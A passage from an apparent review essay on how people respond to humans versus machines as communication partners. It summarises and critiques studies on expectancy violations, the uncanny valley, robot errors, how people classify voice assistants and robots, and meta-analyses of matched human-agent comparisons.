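| The tutor remembers what she said last week | Positive confirmation (second best) | Positive violation (best) |
| The tutor has forgotten it | Negative confirmation (second worst) | Negative violation (worst) |

Suppose the student expects human tutors to remember and software to forget. The software should then get more credit than the human for remembering, and the human more blame for forgetting. A machine can therefore benefit from low expectations by exceeding them. The disruption claim allows no such advantage, because software that remembers as well as a person still lacks a human identity and can at best match the human tutor. The advantage should also be temporary, because once students are used to software that remembers,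 its good memory only confirms a positive expectation.

The evidence from conversations between people is mixed. Burgoon's original experiments failed to confirm the theory. In a 1988 experiment by Burgoon and Hale, which *Nonverbal Behaviors Social Rewards* summarises, people held a discussion with a friend or a stranger who secretly acted warmer or colder than normal. Unexpected coldness lowered the ratings of both friends and strangers, but unexpected warmth brought no clear gain. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites the same work for the idea that violating expectations can have better results than meeting them, which the theory predicts but this experiment did not find.

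In *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory*, Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016) tested the theory on embodied agents (computer characters with a face or body) during a decision-making task. People found unexpectedly good agents more attractive as work partners than any other partner, including humans. But unexpectedly bad agents did no worse than agents that were bad as expected, so the results supported the theory's prediction about positive violations but not negative ones.

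Even the finding about positive violations needs some caution. A violation counts as positive only if the user evaluates it favourably, so it is hardly surprising that these users also rated the agent favourably in other ways. A stricter test would keep the agent's behaviour the same and vary only whether people expect it.

### The same replies from a person and a chatbot

Lew and Walther came close to such a test with their shopping chat. They first asked 97 people to rate, from 1 to 7, what they expected of a human salesperson and of a chatbot. People expected the chatbot to give their messages less individual attention than the human would (4.26 vs. 5.76) but to reply faster (5.63 vs. 5.17).

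Expectancy violations theory predicts that a chatbot with relevant replies will impress people more than an equally relevant human, because people don't expect relevance from a chatbot. It also predicts that a slow chatbot will disappoint people more than an equally slow human.

In the main experiment, another 258 people each watched one of eight versions of a chat on a mock shoe shop's website. The customer had moved to Singapore and could not find shoes in size 10E. In the more relevant version, the representative replied that it could not see the inventory for Singapore and so did not know about a 10E. In the less relevant version, it said it could not see the inventory for every region. Replies took either 8 or 40 seconds, and the representative was a "customer service employee" or a "customer service chatbot". The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

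| | Relevant, fast | Relevant, slow | Less relevant, fast | Less relevant, slow | Human label | Chatbot label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.13 | 3.92 | 4.13 | 3.96 | 4.35 | 4.24 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.73 | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 5.01 | 4.85 |
| Goodwill | 5.21 | 4.12 | 3.91 | 3.67 | 4.27 | 4.21 |
| Attractiveness as a work partner | 5.19 | 3.79 | 3.89 | 3.72 | 4.24 | 4.09 |
| Social attractiveness | 4.48 | 3.40 | 3.56 | 3.19 | 4.06 | 3.30 |

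Being relevant but slow, or fast but vague, was not significantly better than being slow and vague. The chatbot label lowered social attractiveness by 0.76 points but made no significant difference to the other ratings. Both predictions failed, since relevant chatbots were not rated higher than relevant humans and slow chatbots were not penalized more than slow humans.

Lew and Walther conclude that scripts explain their results better than violations do, because people applied the same standards of a good reply to both partners. But the results only partly support scripts. Lew and Walther had expected relevance to help by itself, but it helped only when the reply was also fast. A shared script also can't explain why people liked the chatbot less than the human when both sent the same messages. Lew and Walther suspect that people were reacting to whether the partner was a chatbot or a human,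 regardless of how it behaved.

The experiment may also not have surprised anyone. Lew and Walther measured expectations only in the pilot study, and the difference in relevance was subtle, with viewers rating the relevant replies 4.96 and the less relevant ones 4.42 for how well they built on earlier messages. Eight seconds may seem slow for a chatbot. The participants were also watching someone else's chat, in which the customer bought nothing, and a shop's representative has little power to reward anyone. According to Burgoon's theory, people may be reluctant to give a partner with so little power credit for a pleasant surprise.

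Lew and Walther also excluded 115 of their 485 recruits because those people could not correctly say whether the representative was a human or a chatbot. The results therefore describe people who noticed the label. Many real customers may pay too little attention to the label to be pleased or disappointed by it.

The experiment did not measure uncertainty or social presence, so it is only indirect evidence about the disruption claim. It does show that when a machine is less humanlike than expected, the negative effects differ depending on whether it falls short in behaviour or in identity.

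The results for speed also show that acting more like a human can make a machine worse at its job. People expect humans to be slower than chatbots, but slow replies lowered ratings of both. Lew and Walther cite a 2018 study by Gnewuch and colleagues in which deliberate delays made a chatbot seem more human and more socially present. That fits the disruption claim, but a customer in a hurry may still prefer a chatbot that answers at once, even if it feels less like a person.

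### The uncanny valley

The uncanny valley is the best-known evidence that a more humanlike appearance is not always better. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for a machine as it becomes more humanlike, until a point where affinity drops sharply and the machine seems cold and eerie. In his account, affinity rises again as the machine becomes almost indistinguishable from a person. On a graph, the drop and recovery form a valley.

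Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, pooled 247 effect sizes from 72 studies. The average was g = 1.01, so the ratings or other responses being compared differed by about one standard deviation. This is a large effect, but it is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. When Diel and colleagues left out the 66 least precise effects, the average fell to 0.68.

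Only the near side of the uncanny valley, where people respond worse to an eerie android than to a plainer robot, counts against the disruption claim. The average effect there was 0.64, and it was smallest for positive ratings such as likeability. On the far side, where people respond better to real humans than to near-humans, the average effect was 1.34. The disruption claim also predicts that difference. Some studies have found no valley. In one, affinity rose with human likeness, a result that Kätsyri and colleagues called an "uncanny slope".

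Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some propose that human and nonhuman features clash, as when realistic skin surrounds glassy eyes. Others propose that people struggle to decide whether they are looking at a human or a robot. Other proposed causes are discomfort at a machine that seems to have feelings and an evolved disgust that protects people from disease.

Another proposal is that a humanlike face makes people expect human movement and behaviour, which the machine then fails to deliver. This would make the uncanny valley a case of expectancy violation. An android would do worse than a metal box on wheels, despite being more humanlike, because people don't expect the box to move or behave like a human.

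Four studies in the meta-analysis used pictures of animals, and their average effect was 1.94, almost twice the overall figure. The uncanny valley therefore can't come entirely from a script for talking to people, or from confusion between people and robots. Clashing features and violated expectations both remain possible explanations, since people know what a cat should look like.

Eeriness also differs from the dullness or distance that the disruption claim predicts. Diel and colleagues give the example of the conductor in the 2004 animated film *The Polar Express*, who can seem both kind and uncanny. Similarly, a machine could have a strong social presence that makes it unpleasant to interact with.

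*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found signs of the effect, as people described more humanlike robots in eerier terms. Participants also expected these robots to cite a user's instructions less often when explaining their actions. One suggested reason is that people see a plain robot as a tool that takes orders and a humanlike one as a social being. If so, a robot's appearance affects both which script people apply to it and how well it fits that script.

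Words alone can provoke similar reactions. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) reports what people said when asked whether they liked humanlike text from AI. Some called it "more natural and relatable", while another participant wrote, "It creeps me out a bit when a robot sounds too human." These remarks don't show how common each reaction is, but they suggest that no single degree of human likeness suits everyone.

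### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Diel and colleagues list ten techniques for varying human likeness, and only one puts people in front of a physical robot. Working with a robot may matter more than looking at one, because a robot that people work with can make mistakes. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026, *Science Robotics*) tested two versions of a humanoid robot, each with good and bad performance.

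Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes an experiment in which fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, controlled by a hidden operator. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and offered the occasional "uh-huh". The other half met one that said the same things but never moved.

Each man had three sessions with the robot. Each session began with small talk about subjects such as travel or music. He then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for one of the others. He also ranked five paintings, heard the robot's critique and could change his ranking. The robot made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted him and asked him to repeat himself.

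The errors sharply reduced reported trust whether the robot was expressive or motionless, and they cut its influence on the men's choices by more than half. Reliability therefore mattered more than expressiveness, but Topoglu and colleagues also found that expressiveness amplified the effects of the errors. They conclude that it can make a robot's mistakes disproportionately damaging to trust.

The robots differed partly in what happened after the men's trust in them fell. When the expressive robot made errors, the men showed more activity in prefrontal brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Their levels of oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, were linked to lower trust, and lower trust went with the robot having less influence on their choices. This full set of links appeared only with the expressive robot, and trust and behaviour were more loosely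 connected with the motionless one.

Topoglu and colleagues think that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's errors as glitches. This is plausible, but the brain data can't establish it, because the same regions are active in other kinds of demanding thought. A human partner who made the same errors would have been a useful comparison.

The evidence that expressiveness has an extra negative effect is also weaker than the evidence for the negative effect of errors. The proposed chain of effects from brain to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses, and each group had only 25 men. In a simple comparison between groups of that size, a difference must reach almost 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The errors always came in the last session, when the men may have been tired. Further analyses that varied the order gave only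 weak support for the hormonal pattern, although the results pointed in the same direction.

If the result holds, it fits expectancy violations theory better than the disruption claim. The disruption claim explains why the expressive robot engaged people more, but not why people should react more negatively when it makes the same mistake. In expectancy violations theory, nodding and eye contact lead people to expect a competent partner, so a foolish answer is a worse surprise. A simpler possibility is that people paid more attention to the expressive robot and so noticed more of its mistakes.

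The World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017) reports research in which people liked a robot more when it made errors. This need not contradict the later study, because people can like a robot without trusting it.

Designers could make unreliable machines look more machine-like. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) suggested in *Whose Job Is It Anyway* that machine-like robots may be more suitable where people expect robots to be unreliable. Designers could also tell people what to expect. Lew and Walther cite a 2011 study by Groom and colleagues in which people judged an AI agent more favourably if they were told at the start what to expect and the agent then met those expectations. Without this introduction, they judged it less favourably. The introduction made no difference for a human partner, perhaps because people already had a script for dealing with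 one.

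## How people draw the line between humans and machines

*Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication* (Guzman, 2020) recounts an example that the robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn gave in 2004. A shopper who approaches a sales assistant may wonder who the assistant is, but can see that the assistant is human, which tells the shopper a great deal about what the assistant can do. If the assistant is a robot, the shopper doesn't know basic things about it, such as whether it can talk, understands English, or knows what blue is. The shopper has to work out what the robot is before deciding how to speak to it.

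Labels such as "robot" and "chatbot" lower people's expectations before a conversation starts. They do so only because people already have ideas about how machines differ from humans, and researchers who used the labels in experiments seldom studied those ideas.

### What people say the difference is

Guzman asked 73 US adults the question directly, during longer interviews in libraries, transit stations and other public places in a Midwestern city. Of these, 46 talked about voice assistants such as Siri and 27 about software that writes news stories. More than half named at least two differences, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

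| Difference | Share who named it | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 44% | People feel and share emotions, while computers at most imitate them |
| Intelligence | 44% | Both have some, but of different kinds or in different amounts |
| Autonomy | 26% | People have free will, while computers do what their programs tell them |
| Origin | 18% | People make computers |
| Tool and tool user | 14% | Computers exist for people to use |
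| Human flaws | 12% | People make more mistakes and cut corners |

The ranking is rough, since the counts for autonomy and origin differ by only about six people. It also doesn't show that people disagreed about whether humans or machines are better. One interviewee thought human brains were smarter, while another thought computers knew more. Amy (all names are aliases) trusted machines with hard decisions because they have no emotions to cloud their logic. Devon worried about the same lack of emotion, and compared a computer to King Solomon proposing to cut the baby in half, except that the computer would not see what was terrible about it.

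Many interviewees explained one difference between humans and machines by another. Janet said that a computer lacks emotion because a human programmed it. Others said that a computer can't act on its own because people write its program. Brenda also started from the fact that humans make computers, but she thought that computers might go further than their makers because they never get tired.

These ways of reasoning affect whether a machine can cross the line by behaving differently. Rosa, who enjoyed Siri's jokes, thought Siri was "bridging the line between technology and human emotions". Someone who reasons like Janet can dismiss the same jokes as more programming. Guzman concludes that the emotional boundary is blurring, but this can only happen for people who judge emotion by what they see and hear. The interviews don't show how many people do.

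Some interviewees also used the differences to choose whom or what to talk to. Dolores avoided Siri because she thought computers couldn't cope with anything outside their programming. Nicki thought computers knew more than people, so she used Siri to check what people told her. Curtis would consult a computer about some things, but he preferred to ask a teacher with 20 years' experience how to teach a lesson.

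It is less certain that their ideas about computers caused these choices. Guzman selected cases where people's behaviour matched the difference they had named, so it is unclear how many interviewees acted against their own definitions. People's experiences with machines could also have shaped their ideas. Dolores, for example, might have come to think that computers are inflexible because a voice assistant once failed to understand her.

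Two-thirds of the interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly all lived in or around a city. The interview topic may also have shaped the answers. Nobody named communication as a difference, probably because everyone had been discussing machines that communicate. The interviews also predate chatbots built on large language models. Dolores said that a computer can't notice that something didn't work and try something else, which chatbots now do when they correct their own faulty code.

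### Humans, apes and robots

Asking how humans differ from computers assumes that the two belong in different categories. Autumn Edwards avoided this assumption in a 2018 task that asked people to pair two of three things: a human, an ape and a robot. She had noticed that some people treated a humanoid robot like a person, others like a pet and others like a computer, and she wanted to know whether they were thinking of it as different kinds of thing.

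Etzrodt and Engesser (2021) report in *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things* that more than half of participants set the robot apart because it is artificial and not alive. Others paired it with the human because both can talk and understand, and because they seemed alike in body, intellect and behaviour. The majority judged the robot by its nature and origin, while the minority judged it mostly by its abilities. A more capable robot might bring more people to the minority view, but it would still be artificial, so the majority's reason would still hold.

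Comments people write in their own words show a similar division. In *LIVING WITH ROBOTS*, Mays, Lei and Katz (2020) sorted 591 comments from a survey about robots into themes. The largest theme was the robot as a tool or machine (32.5% of comments), and the next was relationships between humans and robots (26.9%). Another 10.7% of comments concerned robot rights. These percentages measure what people wrote about, which isn't always what they believed. For example, someone who writes that nobody could be friends with a robot is writing about relationships but thinks of the robot as a machine.

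### Is Alexa a thing or a person?

Voice assistants are hard to classify as people or things because they have no face or body of their own, but they answer questions and call themselves "I". Etzrodt and Engesser asked 853 students and 435 staff at a large German university to classify either Alexa or the Google Assistant. Each participant played four recorded answers, all under 20 seconds, and then placed the assistant on a scale from 1 ("thing") to 101 ("person").

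Etzrodt and Engesser interpret the ratings with an idea from the psychologist Jean Piaget. When people meet something puzzling, they either fit it into a category they already have or adjust their categories. A rating at either end of the scale counts as fitting the assistant into an existing category, and any other rating counts as an adjustment.

| Rating | Interpretation | Students | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
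| 1 | Thing | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| 2–33 | Thing with some traits of a person | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| 34–66 | Mixture of the two | 17.4% | 15.6% |
| 67–100 | Person with some traits of a thing | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 101 | Person | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Etzrodt and Engesser conclude that voice assistants are "personified things", which people group with things but credit with some attributes of a person. They suggest this is why people call the same assistant both "she" and "it", and respond to it socially but also insult it.

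The two samples gave very similar results, which supports this. Students also placed Alexa further from "thing" if they thought that it behaved and thought somewhat as they did, paid attention and understood them. A statistical model that combined these impressions with facts about the users and their previous experience accounted for 34% of the variation in ratings. But students may have credited Alexa with more understanding because they already saw it as a little like a person.

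The ratings could also simply mean that most people think Alexa is a thing. In the same analysis, the typical student's rating was about 15, near the bottom of the scale. Even a rating of 2 counts as an adjusted category, although a student who chose it may just have been avoiding the extreme answer.

Ratings near the middle are harder to interpret. A student who chose 50 may have thought that Alexa was half thing and half person, that it was neither, or that the question made no sense. The further students' ratings were from "thing", the less certain they were of their answer (a correlation of −.54), which suggests that some middle ratings meant "don't know". Only 2.6% of invited students took part, and those with a strong interest in voice assistants may have been more likely to reply.

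A single rating also can't show whether people change their minds from one moment to the next. In Guzman's earlier interviews, people switched between "she" and "it" when they talked about Siri, and tended to treat Siri as a thing when their attention moved from the voice to the program behind it. Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal (2023), in *Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment*, similarly argue that users ascribe agency to a smart speaker and withdraw it again as they talk. For example, a family might ask Alexa what it thinks of the weather and, a minute later, discuss whether to unplug it. If how people classify Alexa depends on what they are paying attention to, Etzrodt and Engesser's recordings of Alexa talking may have made it seem more like a person than it usually does at home.

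### A third category?

In *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues suggest that two categories are too few and that robots with personalities may represent a new basic category of being. This is mainly a claim about how people think. Kahn (2007) had already distinguished claims about how people think of humanlike robots from claims about what those robots are. Children could come to place robots in a category between the living and the non-living even if biologists never did.

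The main evidence comes from an experiment with Robovie, a robot that many children called neither living nor non-living. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) ended each session with a staged injustice. An experimenter interrupted a guessing game and ordered Robovie into a closet. Robovie, which the researchers controlled remotely, protested that it hadn't had enough chances to guess and said it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

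In the interviews, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. They thought that it deserved fair treatment and that nobody should harm it psychologically. But they did not think it should have the right to vote or to be paid for its work, and they accepted that people could sell it.

People think of dogs in roughly this way. They believe that a dog has feelings, keeps people company and shouldn't suffer, yet they buy and sell dogs and don't let them vote. Perhaps the children were extending a familiar category to something that isn't alive. Earlier research on AIBO, a robot dog, is consistent with this. Kahn and colleagues report that 76% of children in one study gave AIBO some moral standing, compared with 86% for a real dog. They add that the measure was doubtful, because a child who says it is wrong to throw AIBO away may only be thinking of what it cost.

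The 15-year-olds were less likely than the 9- and 12-year-olds to think of Robovie as a mental, social and moral being, though more than half still did. Children may therefore partly grow out of the idea. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, whose boldest prediction is about children who grow up among advanced social robots. According to *Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022), the version that Kahn and Solace Shen put forward in *NOC NOC, Who's There?* (2017) predicts that these children will form a third category with the same standing as "animal" and "artefact". Fifteen minutes with one robot can't test that prediction, and neither can the similar ratings that German students and older staff gave to voice assistants, because most of the students were already teenagers when Siri appeared.

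Weisman doubts that robots are exceptional enough to need their own category, because plants, germs and spirits have always been hard to class as animate or inanimate. Plants are alive but don't seem to act, which confuses young children, and a ghost acts but is by definition no longer alive. If people have managed with these cases for thousands of years, the line between animate and inanimate was never as sharp as the hypothesis assumes.

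Weisman proposes that people also consider which kinds of causes affect a thing. Suppose a delivery robot stops in a hospital corridor. A nurse might think that its wheel is stuck, a physical explanation, or that it is looking for the lift, a psychological one. She won't think that it is ill, a biological one. People apply physical and psychological explanations to robots, and perhaps social ones, but not biological ones. They can do so without deciding whether a robot is animate.

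This explanation accounts for children who say that Robovie has feelings but isn't alive. It doesn't explain as well why other children wouldn't say either way whether Robovie was living, since anyone who rules out biological causes should find that question easy. Perhaps children take "living" to include having thoughts and wishes as well as biology. Weisman suggests testing how people reason about a robot's mind, for example by asking whether they expect it to work less well at night, as a tired person's would.

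People can usually apply a settled category quickly and confidently, as when they call a spaniel an animal. The German students' uncertainty suggests that no settled category existed for voice assistants in 2018, though one may have been forming.

### Communication without the category

If people can't agree on what a voice assistant is, researchers may be unwise to start by classifying each partner as human or machine. Banks and de Graaf (2020), in *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model*, propose looking instead at what each partner does.

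Banks and de Graaf start from the transmission model that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver published in 1949, in which a source encodes a message and sends it through a channel, and a receiver decodes it. They argue that a person or a machine can fill any of these roles, whereas researchers who treat machines only as channels leave the other roles to people. A witness who memorises a licence plate to repeat to the police, for example, is acting as a channel.

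The main example is a smart toothbrush. In the usual analysis, a person is the source, the brush is the channel, and an app receives data about each stroke and gives the person feedback. But the brush can also be the source when it sends data to its software, prompting a reminder beep. The software is then the sender of the beep, the brush is the channel, and the person is the receiver. An analysis that always begins with the person would treat the beep as a product feature rather than a message.

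Banks and de Graaf suggest three criteria for deciding whether something can fill a role:

- *Agency* is the capacity to make a difference through action.
- *Interactivity* is the capacity for an exchange in which each message depends on the one before.
- *Influence* is the capacity to have an effect on the other party.

Because these criteria mention neither humans nor machines, they apply to a new device before anyone has classified it. Banks and de Graaf prefer using them to adding a third category, which would need revising as machines changed.

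The criteria are broad, however. Banks and de Graaf cite a speed bump as something with agency, since it makes drivers slow down, and compare a game controller's vibration to a person crying "ouch" after a push. They don't say how much agency or interactivity a role requires, so the model can't yet explain why talking to Siri seems more like communication than brushing one's teeth does. Lombard and Xu's theory has a similar problem, since under it even using a hammer has a social element.

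The model also allows that people distinguish humans from machines in their own minds. A researcher can define communication without mentioning either and still find that people talk differently once they hear whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

### The case for machinelike robots

In *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots*, Sandry objects to the assumption that communication works best between partners who are alike. Designers often give social robots faces and voices so that people will find them familiar. Sandry traces this to the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea that people understand an unfamiliar body by analogy with their own, though Husserl never said how similar the two bodies had to be. Against this view, Sandry cites Emmanuel Levinas, who held that the difference between two parties is what gives them a reason to communicate.

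The practical argument is that a robot that must resemble a person gives up useful abilities. A bomb-disposal robot can enter narrow spaces and carry sensors for heat or chemicals. The PackBot and Talon robots that soldiers used in Iraq and Afghanistan look nothing like people or animals, and human operators control almost everything they do. Soldiers still gave them names, and one said of a robot called Frankenstein, "He was part of our team, one of us." When their robot was damaged, soldiers wanted that same one repaired rather than replaced.

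Sandry's other example is AUR, a robotic desk lamp that Guy Hoffman built at MIT. A person had to direct the lamp to one of three lecterns and tell it what colour of light to shine. In one version of the task, the lamp learned the sequence and began to move before the person asked. Once, a participant sent it to the wrong lectern. The lamp turned first towards the next lectern in the sequence it had learned and then back towards the participant. Without speech or a face, it had communicated something useful, and the participant paused, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

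Hoffman tried to make AUR look like an ordinary lamp so that people wouldn't see it as a person or an animal. One participant still felt that they and AUR had become "good friends". Sandry calls this *tempered anthropomorphism*, in which people read a machine's movements as if it were somewhat alive but stay aware from its form that it is a machine.

These cases show that people can treat a robot as a partner even when it lacks a humanlike form, which counts against the view that every departure from the human model disrupts communication. They don't show that machinelike robots are better partners, because nobody compared them with humanlike robots doing the same job. The soldiers' attachment may also have had little to do with communication. Sandry discusses Ian Roderick's argument that soldiers valued the robots for saving lives, and a soldier may be just as reluctant to part with a helmet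 that stopped a bullet.

People in these encounters still likened the robots to living things. Soldiers who called a robot brave, for example, were comparing it with a person or a dog. Sandry accepts that such comparisons are unavoidable and argues only against designing robots to resemble people or animals.

### Act, mean, relate

Edwards and Etzrodt (2025) make the broadest proposal in *Being and becoming in human–machine communication*. Both had studied how people classify machines, but they now want the field to focus less on categories and inner states and more on symbols and relationships. Their Act-Mean-Relate paradigm holds that communication with a machine depends on the machine's capacity to act, signify something, and enter into a relation.

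A voice assistant in a child's bedroom, for example, acts when it turns off the light, and the child understands its "Good night." If the two exchange these words every evening, the child may come to expect them, and the exchange becomes a small relationship. All of this can happen without the child deciding whether the assistant is a thing, a person or something in between.

In their model, Banks and de Graaf examine what each party can do. Etzrodt and Edwards (2026), in *The epistemic power of human–machine communication*, instead describe agency and meaning as emerging in a particular situation, not as fixed properties that a machine has or lacks. The bedroom assistant might therefore be a communicator for the child and an appliance for the father who resets it.

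This fits the evidence that people change their view of a machine during a conversation. It also makes the paradigm hard to test, since almost any outcome can count as what emerged in that situation. Edwards and Etzrodt offer it as a foundation for a field that contains many theories, and such a foundation needn't make predictions of its own. But predicting whether the child will say "good night" to a new device requires another theory.

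### Does meaning need a mind?

All three proposals face the objection that a machine can't mean anything by what it says. Etzrodt and Engesser explain that, for the sociologist Alfred Schütz, people who share a world understand each other's actions by drawing on their own experience and what they assume the other person has experienced. When a colleague says "I'm freezing," both the colleague and the listener have been cold before, whereas a voice assistant that says it never has. One of Guzman's interviewees, a man of almost 70, similarly distinguished the knowledge he had gained by living from the knowledge an AI had accumulated.

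Banks and de Graaf reply that meaning made by machines may be "different from but not lesser than" meaning made by humans. They define meaning-making as a system's response to a signal after it extracts information from the signal and assigns it value. This answers the objection mostly by changing the definition. A thermostat also makes meaning in this sense, since it extracts information from the air and responds to it, so the definition would probably not reassure most people who doubt that Alexa means what it says.

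Sandry's argument suggests a better reply, which is that people never share all of each other's experience. A man can understand a woman's account of childbirth, and a sighted person can talk to someone who has been blind from birth. If communication required the same experience on both sides, much human conversation would not count as communication. The objector can answer that these people have all felt hunger and pain and had a childhood, and a machine has not. The dispute is then about how much two parties must have in common, and nobody has established a minimum.

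Language may supply some of what is missing. Etzrodt and Engesser point out that an assistant's words refer to a social world that it appears to share with its users. When the assistant says that the train leaves at nine, the sentence has its ordinary meaning regardless of what happens inside the device, and the user can act on it.

That reply works well for train times but less well for words that depend on a state of mind. If an assistant plays the wrong song and says "Sorry about that", the user understands and may answer "No problem". Researchers can explain that answer without deciding whether the assistant meant what it said. But if an apology requires regret, and the assistant can't feel any, then it hasn't apologized, even if the user responds as though it has.

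## What the human-machine boundary predicts

Suppose Nadia and Omar each plan a household budget by text chat with an adviser that sends them identical messages. Nadia believes a person is typing, while Omar believes the messages come from software. Afterwards, they each rate the adviser and decide whether to take its advice to change energy supplier. A researcher checks their budgets for errors and gives them £10 each, which they may share with the adviser.

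If a thousand people were in Nadia's position and a thousand in Omar's, any difference between the groups would come from the partner label. The table shows what four views predict for Omar's group compared with Nadia's.

| | Trust in the advice | Liking for the adviser | Moral concern (sharing the £10) | Task performance (accuracy of the budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASA | Same | Same | Same | Same |
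| Anthropocentric expectancy bias | Lower | Lower | Lower | No clear prediction |
| Machine heuristic | Higher on objective matters | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Threshold model | Lower | Lower | Lower | Same, if automatic |

Some of these entries attribute more to a theory than some of its proponents claim. CASA predicts "same" throughout only if people respond to machines as strongly as to each other, which some of its defenders deny. Researchers who study the expectancy bias predicted lower liking and social presence before a conversation, so the entries for trust and moral concern extend their idea. All three entries also assume that low expectations last through the conversation.

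### The machine heuristic

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that saves people from weighing all the evidence. S. Shyam Sundar proposes that signs of a machine on the screen remind users of a general belief about machines, which they then apply to the case at hand. If Omar believes that machines are accurate and impartial, he should be more willing than Nadia to accept advice about energy prices. He may be less willing to accept advice about lending money to his brother, because the same stereotype includes the belief that machines are bad at judging feelings.

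In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) studied 160 people who made airline reservations through an online agent. People were more likely to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. People who believed more strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy disclosed more to the machine than others did, but no more to the human. In Penn State's report on the study, Sundar says that the kind of agent made no difference to people who lacked this belief.

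The link to belief makes this better evidence than a simple difference between two agents would be. It also means that the heuristic describes only some users. Others believe the opposite, that machines can't make nuanced judgements, so the theory could explain almost any result unless researchers measure these beliefs separately.

People may also trust a machine but distrust what the company that runs it will do with their information. In two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 people, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli found that participants trusted a brand less after giving information to AI than after giving it to a human. Participants assumed that the AI would share the information with a larger audience, and they felt more exploited. This doesn't contradict the airline experiment, which measured what people disclosed, not what they thought of the airline afterwards.

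### The threshold model

The psychologist Jim Blascovich and his colleagues developed the threshold model of social influence to explain behaviour in virtual reality, where an *avatar* is a figure that a person controls and an *agent* is one that a computer controls. The two may look identical. According to the model, people respond socially to a figure once it passes a threshold, and it is more likely to pass if they believe a human mind is behind it or if it looks and moves realistically. A crude cartoon can therefore be enough if the user thinks a friend is moving it, while a figure the user thinks a computer controls has to be more lifelike.

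The threshold also depends on the type of response. Han (2024) distinguishes automatic responses, such as reflexes, from deliberate ones. Someone may flinch when a virtual figure lunges at them, whoever controls it, but they are more likely to apologise for bumping into it if they think a person will hear. When two figures behave equally realistically, the model predicts that the label will affect deliberate responses but not automatic ones.

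Under this model, CASA holds for reflexes but not for considered behaviour. The model is harder to apply to text chat, where hardly any responses are reflexes. Omar's decision about his energy supplier looks deliberate, but he may accept the advice without much thought. Researchers need to classify each response as reflexive or considered before they see the results, because otherwise the model can fit any result.

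### What the matched comparisons found

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, gathered the studies that come closest to the thought experiment. They found 162 comparisons in which the human and machine partners were matched on performance, though their voices and appearance could differ. They could pool 146 of these, published between 2003 and 2024, with 468 effect sizes.

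They analysed 23 kinds of response separately. An earlier meta-analysis of avatars and agents had combined feelings, bodily reactions and task performance into one measure of social influence, which could hide the patterns the four views disagree about.

The table lists selected results. Hedges' g is the difference measured in units of standard deviation, and a negative value means a lower score with the machine. The confidence interval is the range of average differences reasonably compatible with the data.

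| Response | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 6,003 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 1,726 |
| Agency attributed to partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 16.6 |
| Responsibility attributed to partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 512 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 10,296 |
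| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 41.4 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 3.5 |
| Trust, as people report it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Trust, as people act on it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Social alignment | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 0.06 |

The responses in the first seven rows were weaker towards machines than towards people. Prosocial behaviour means voluntary acts that benefit the partner, such as giving money in a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. A randomly chosen person with a human partner would behave more prosocially than a randomly chosen person with a machine partner about 68% of the time. Moral engagement includes moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt. The results for both prosocial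 behaviour and moral engagement were fairly consistent from study to study.

Giving less to a machine may be sensible, because software can't spend £5. But it is still evidence against the idea that people overlook what their partner is, since they could hardly adjust their generosity without considering the label. People also treat machines differently when no money is involved. Edwards and Edwards mention a 2005 robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which every participant was willing to give the robot the strongest electric shock. In Milgram's best-known version, where participants thought the victim was a person, about a third stopped before the strongest shock.

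People do show machines some consideration, however. In Cyberball, a computer game in which players throw a ball to each other, players can leave someone out. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which participants compensated by including a machine player that others had ostracised, though they did so less than in studies with human players. CASA is therefore right that people apply a social rule to machines here, but wrong if it implies that they apply it as strongly as they do to humans.

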